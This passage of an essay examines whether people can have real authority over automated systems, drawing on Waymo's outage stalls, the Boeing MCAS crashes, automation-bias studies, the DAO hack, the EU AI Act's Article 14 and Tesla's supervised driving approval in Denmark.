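Chow's rule helps explain what went wrong, because it assumes that the penalty for asking is known in each case. For a single car at a dark light, the penalty is a delay of a few seconds, but the delay grows when many cars ask at once. Suppose ten workers take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 30 the queue grows by ten a minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. The next car to ask will wait 15 minutes, so the fleet can block the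 city even when every car follows a sensible rule.

Waymo's designers had, in effect, assumed that requests would come a few at a time. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Stanford CIS noted another problem with treating each car as independent. Some cars were blocking each other, so workers might have to move them in a particular order. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

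After the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as without power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the product manager Chinmay Jain as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." People still make the decision, once for the region instead of once for every car at every light. This greatly shortens the queue of requests, but a mistake about the region could affect every car in it.

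The change applies to power cuts, but other events can also strand many cars at once. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display the following summer, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. With an earthquake in mind, San Francisco has asked the state to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to rehearse them with the city's emergency services, on the road if necessary.

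## Does the power to overrule a system give people real authority?

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's remote workers were allowed to decide what the waiting cars should do, but there were too many cars for them to decide in time. Bau's fourth premise concerns people in their position. He thinks people should make the decisions about using a machine, and that they can do this only if they can see whether it acts the way they want.

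One view is that people can have authority over a system without understanding its rules, and need only an override, a power to stop the system or replace its decision. For example, a park keeper with a key can open the gate for an ambulance without knowing why it stayed shut.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what gets decided. In their model, a boss who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority even though the boss keeps the right to decide. Someone who oversees software can end up in the boss's position. To have real authority, they need to know what the software is doing and have enough time and working controls to overrule it.

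### Two switches in the cockpit

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle enough like the previous model that pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

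MCAS originally followed a simple rule. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved it again. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

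On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than the other. The nose kept dropping, and the first officer said the aircraft was "too heavy to hold back". A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned that they were diving. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser from its electric motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

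The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer. One activation moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer put back only 0.2. Eventually a pull of 103 pounds on the control column couldn't hold the nose up. The certification rules allow 75 pounds, and only briefly. The crew never used the cutout switches, and all 189 people on board died.

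KNKT's report, as quoted by The Independent, found that the absence of MCAS from the manuals and training "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems". Democrats on a US House committee later accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republicans on the committee called the Democrats' report partisan.

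Pilots who knew the rule could have predicted that the nose would keep dropping for as long as the reading stayed high, and that a short burst of trim would gain them only five seconds. They would also have known that extending the flaps stops MCAS. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the accident crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes but then retracted them.

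Knowing the rule might even have kept the aircraft on the ground. The captain who had successfully overruled the software with the cutout switches the day before didn't understand what he had stopped. He reported three instrument warnings to the engineers but mentioned neither the runaway stabiliser nor the switches. An engineer flushed the air-pressure instruments, although the fault was in the angle sensor, and released the aircraft. The next crew therefore learned nothing from the captain's use of the switches.

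Some people at Boeing did understand the rule. Engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly by mistake, and judged this no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would trim the nose back up each time. Their simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but, according to the NTSB, left out the warnings and the shaking control column that a faulty sensor would also cause. Bau asks that one competent person be able to understand the rules, and Boeing had several, but they were not in the cockpit and were wrong about how the pilots would respond.

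MCAS's design also relied on pilots responding correctly nearly every time. Boeing told KNKT that over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 false or genuine stall warnings of this kind around takeoff, or about one per 10 million hours, mostly because of faulty angle sensors. If every such fault triggered MCAS, crews would have to handle about 99 in 100 correctly to keep the resulting crashes below one per billion hours. The official reports describe three crews who faced this failure, and one of them succeeded.

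### What the manual could not fix

Pilots had been able to learn about MCAS for four months before the second accident. In November 2018 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, required the flight manual to describe the symptoms and to tell pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

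On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew encountered the same kind of fault, discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the switches had also cut off the pilots' own electric trim. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working. The flight data suggest that the crew turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

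Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report gave repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB called the report's finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every airline flying the MAX. It also thought a crew who followed the existing procedures could have recovered. That may be right, but a safety assessment also has to consider what crews are likely to do. After both accidents, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the pilots had not responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

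Boeing changed the software as well as the manuals and training. According to Boeing, MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't overcome it by pulling on the control column. With that last change, pilots can keep control of the nose even if they have never heard of MCAS. So people don't always need to understand a system to have effective authority over it. But someone had to understand MCAS to redesign it that way, and until then the pilots needed to understand it themselves.

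### Out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mainly on factories and power stations. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. So the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Overriding a system well gets harder as the system improves. People lose skills they don't use, so after a few years an expert who only monitors may have the skills of a beginner. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big for anyone to correct.

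At the rate Boeing reported, a pilot who flew 737s for 900 hours a year for 30 years would have about a 1 in 350 chance of ever getting one of those stall warnings. On the accident flight, after the captain asked the first officer to carry out an emergency procedure from memory, the first officer took about four minutes to find the right checklist. Pilots of the previous model had to memorise the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which could have stopped MCAS, but the course for moving to the MAX didn't repeat it.

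Doctors may lose skills in the same way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

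Bainbridge recommended regular practice, by hand or in a simulator, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training because people rarely have to intervene. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as particular responses. This partly supports Bau, since a person who knows what a machine is doing can work out a response that no training course covered. But Bainbridge also thought that people develop usable knowledge by using it and seeing the results. A pilot who read a rule once, two years ago, may not remember it in an emergency.

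### Correcting the right decisions

Governments often rely on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may disregard an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can cite a person's oversight to justify a faulty algorithm and then blame that person when it fails.

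The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common mistaken assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide and that a system will hand unusual cases over to them.

A little arithmetic shows why overseeing a good system is hard. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the overseer corrects a share c of its mistakes but also wrongly overrules a share f of its correct decisions. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

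e × c > (1 − e) × f.

If the system makes 5 mistakes in 100 cases and the overseer corrects 60% of them, that removes 3. But if the overseer also overrules 4% of the 95 correct decisions, that adds 3.8, and the total rises from 5 to 5.8. With a better system that makes only one mistake in 100, the same overseer would raise the total from 1 to about 4.4. (If missing a mistake does more harm than wrongly overruling a correct decision, the overseer may still be worth having.)

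Experiments suggest that many overseers fail this test. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both only when the people alone did better than the AI alone.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined real bail decisions in which judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When judges overruled it, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% performed better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

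Expertise helps people overrule a system when it is wrong, but often not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was correct 82% and 46% of the time. Even the most experienced radiologists accepted many suggestions that they would probably have rejected if they had looked at the X-ray first.

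The power to overrule worked better at an American child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the county's software sometimes showed them the wrong risk score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they could judge the risk from the caller's account and the family's records.

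The successful judges and the hotline staff both had useful information that didn't come from the machine. They didn't need to know how the algorithm worked to notice that it had probably made a mistake about one family. This counts against the strongest reading of Bau's premise, that people must understand a system before they can overrule it well. But independent information helps with only one case at a time. To decide whether to use the system at all, or to predict what it will do next year, the county would still need to know something about how it behaves in general.

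Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan. An agency could estimate c and f by inserting known mistakes among ordinary cases and counting how many its staff correct. This would be better evidence of their authority than a job description that gives them the right to make corrections.

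### Responding to human reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that control involves more than the operator's last-minute choice. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) grew out of the debate over weapons that choose their own targets. Many participants wanted a person "in the loop", but a soldier who presses a button whenever a screen turns red meets that requirement and may control very little.

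They propose two conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons count against an action, the system should not perform it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to appreciate that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

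The automatic park gate fails the tracking condition because it responds to weight and not to people's reasons for banning vehicles. A keeper with a key can let an ambulance through, but the gate will still shut out the next one. A gate with a working ambulance button might satisfy the condition even when no keeper is on duty.

MCAS also failed the tracking condition. People wanted the nose to come down when the aircraft was close to stalling, but the software responded to a sensor reading whether or not it was accurate. It also kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had repeatedly moved the stabiliser the other way, which was good evidence that they had a reason to keep the nose up. The tracing condition is harder to judge, because the engineers understood the software but misjudged its effects in a busy cockpit, while the pilots saw the effects without knowing about the software.

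These conditions add a standard for the machine's behaviour before anyone needs to intervene, and they require that somebody be in a position to answer for it. The tracing condition is close to Bau's requirement that one competent person understand some of the rules. But that person could be a designer far away, so a system might satisfy the condition while its operator has no effective authority. The tracking condition is also vague about whose reasons count. The city's interest in clear streets was a good reason for Cruise to program its cars to pull over after a collision, but the safety of a woman under one car was a good reason for that car to stay put. A machine can't respond to the right reason in such a case unless people have decided which should prevail, and they often haven't, as Hart noted about laws.

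### Overruling a public ledger

In 2017, Bau responded to enthusiasm for currencies that no bank controls by asking whether faith in code was well placed. The year before, users of one such currency had faced a program that nobody had a recognised right to overrule.

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum, a public ledger that records payments in a currency called ether and runs programs. Investors would vote on which projects to fund, and a program held their money. The fund raised ether worth about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Anyone could read the program's code, and under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

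The flaw was in the order of a few instructions. Suppose an investor with 100 ether in the fund asked to withdraw it. The program checked the balance, paid out 100, and only then set the balance to zero. But the recipient could be another program, which would run as soon as it received the payment. An attacker wrote one that requested the same withdrawal again while the balance was still 100. After 20 withdrawals, it would have 2,000 ether. Setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented this.

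Programmers had publicly discussed this kind of flaw a few days earlier, and one of the people behind the DAO had assured investors on June 12 that their money was safe. On June 17 the attacker began withdrawing about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund. But another of the DAO's rules stopped the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, during which Ethereum's users argued about whether to take it back.

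Supporters of intervention considered this an ordinary theft. They argued that investors had agreed to a fund that would pay each of them their own share, and that everyone knew the program had done something else by mistake. They also argued that leaving so much ether with one thief would endanger the whole network, and that no one would have to accept the change, because people who disliked it could keep running the old software.

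Opponents replied that investors had accepted terms under which the code was final. Somebody claiming to be the attacker wrote that they had simply used a feature of the program. Opponents also argued that if a majority could rewrite the ledger after one bad outcome, governments and powerful users would demand rewrites after others, and nobody could rely on the ledger. Many of those arguing for a rescue had put money into the fund. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% supported intervention, but only about 5% of all ether took part.

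On July 20 most of the network adopted a new version of the software, which moved the money to a program from which investors could withdraw it. Some users refused and kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic. (An earlier plan to freeze the money had failed because researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. The override needed testing too.)

The supporters had the better argument about what investors had agreed to, because people who accept a program's rules don't usually mean to accept every mistake in it. But the opponents were right to worry about consistency. In 2017 a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether by disabling code that other people's accounts depended on, and this time Ethereum did not change its ledger to recover the funds.

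Ethereum's users were in roughly the opposite position to the Lion Air pilots, who had formal authority but did not know what they were fighting. Nobody had a formal right to overrule the DAO, but the people running the network knew what had happened and had several weeks and the technical means to reverse it. Because the harm was reversible, they didn't need to have predicted the flaw. Bau says people need rules so that they can anticipate what a machine will do. Anticipation matters much more in an aircraft than on a ledger, where people can sometimes wait for the outcome and then decide whether to accept it.

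### Responsibility in law

The EU's AI Act will soon require some of what people need to have effective authority over high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

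Article 14 was originally due to apply to many of these systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The article will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

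The article requires more than a stop button and, like Bau, includes some understanding of the system among its requirements. But companies need only enable this oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not expressly require the evidence Green wants, which would show that overseers correct the right decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the article's focus on the companies that supply AI, because the setting in which people use a system can cause over-reliance too. For example, bank staff who have only 30 seconds to check each loan may rely too much on the system, even if its supplier designed the screen well.

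Cars come under separate rules. In June 2026 Denmark's road traffic authority provisionally approved Tesla's driver assistance system, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Electrek's *Tesla ‘FSD’ approved in Denmark, 4th European country in 2 months* says the authority accepted the Netherlands' approval after reviewing the technical documents itself. The Danish approval depends on the Dutch one, which would lapse if the EU rejected the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Full Self-Driving Rollout to Begin Soon in Denmark* (2026). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says the car is not self-driving, despite the system's name, and that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control.

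The driver of a car that brakes automatically has formal authority, because the steering wheel and brakes still work. Whether that is enough depends on how much time the driver has to use them. At 90 km/h, a car travels 25 metres a second and needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²). Suppose the system normally starts braking for a stationary queue from 70 metres away. Until the car passes that point without slowing, the driver has no reason to think anything is wrong. The driver then has 25 metres, or one second, to notice and brake. A driver who doesn't know where the car usually starts braking will probably notice later. Always braking at 80 metres would be safe, but the driver would then hardly be using the system.

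The Dutch evidence doesn't settle how well drivers manage this. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 RDW test runs and reports that nearly 40,000 cars have since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands. But that record reflects the system and its drivers together, so it can't show how often the system would have failed alone, or how many drivers would catch its mistakes if it made them so rarely that drivers had stopped expecting them.

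The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for a second to avoid false alarms. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

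That driver was partly to blame, and Danish drivers will be too if they fall asleep or watch a film. They choose when to use the system, and they can control where they look. But Tesla controls when the car brakes and can change this with a software update, so it largely determines how much time a driver has to correct a mistake. Making the driver responsible for both means holding them responsible for something Tesla controls. Tesla may still owe compensation if a defect in its software injures someone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. While such a car is driving itself, the person behind the wheel is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company is responsible instead. If the car signals them to take over, it must give them enough time to do so.
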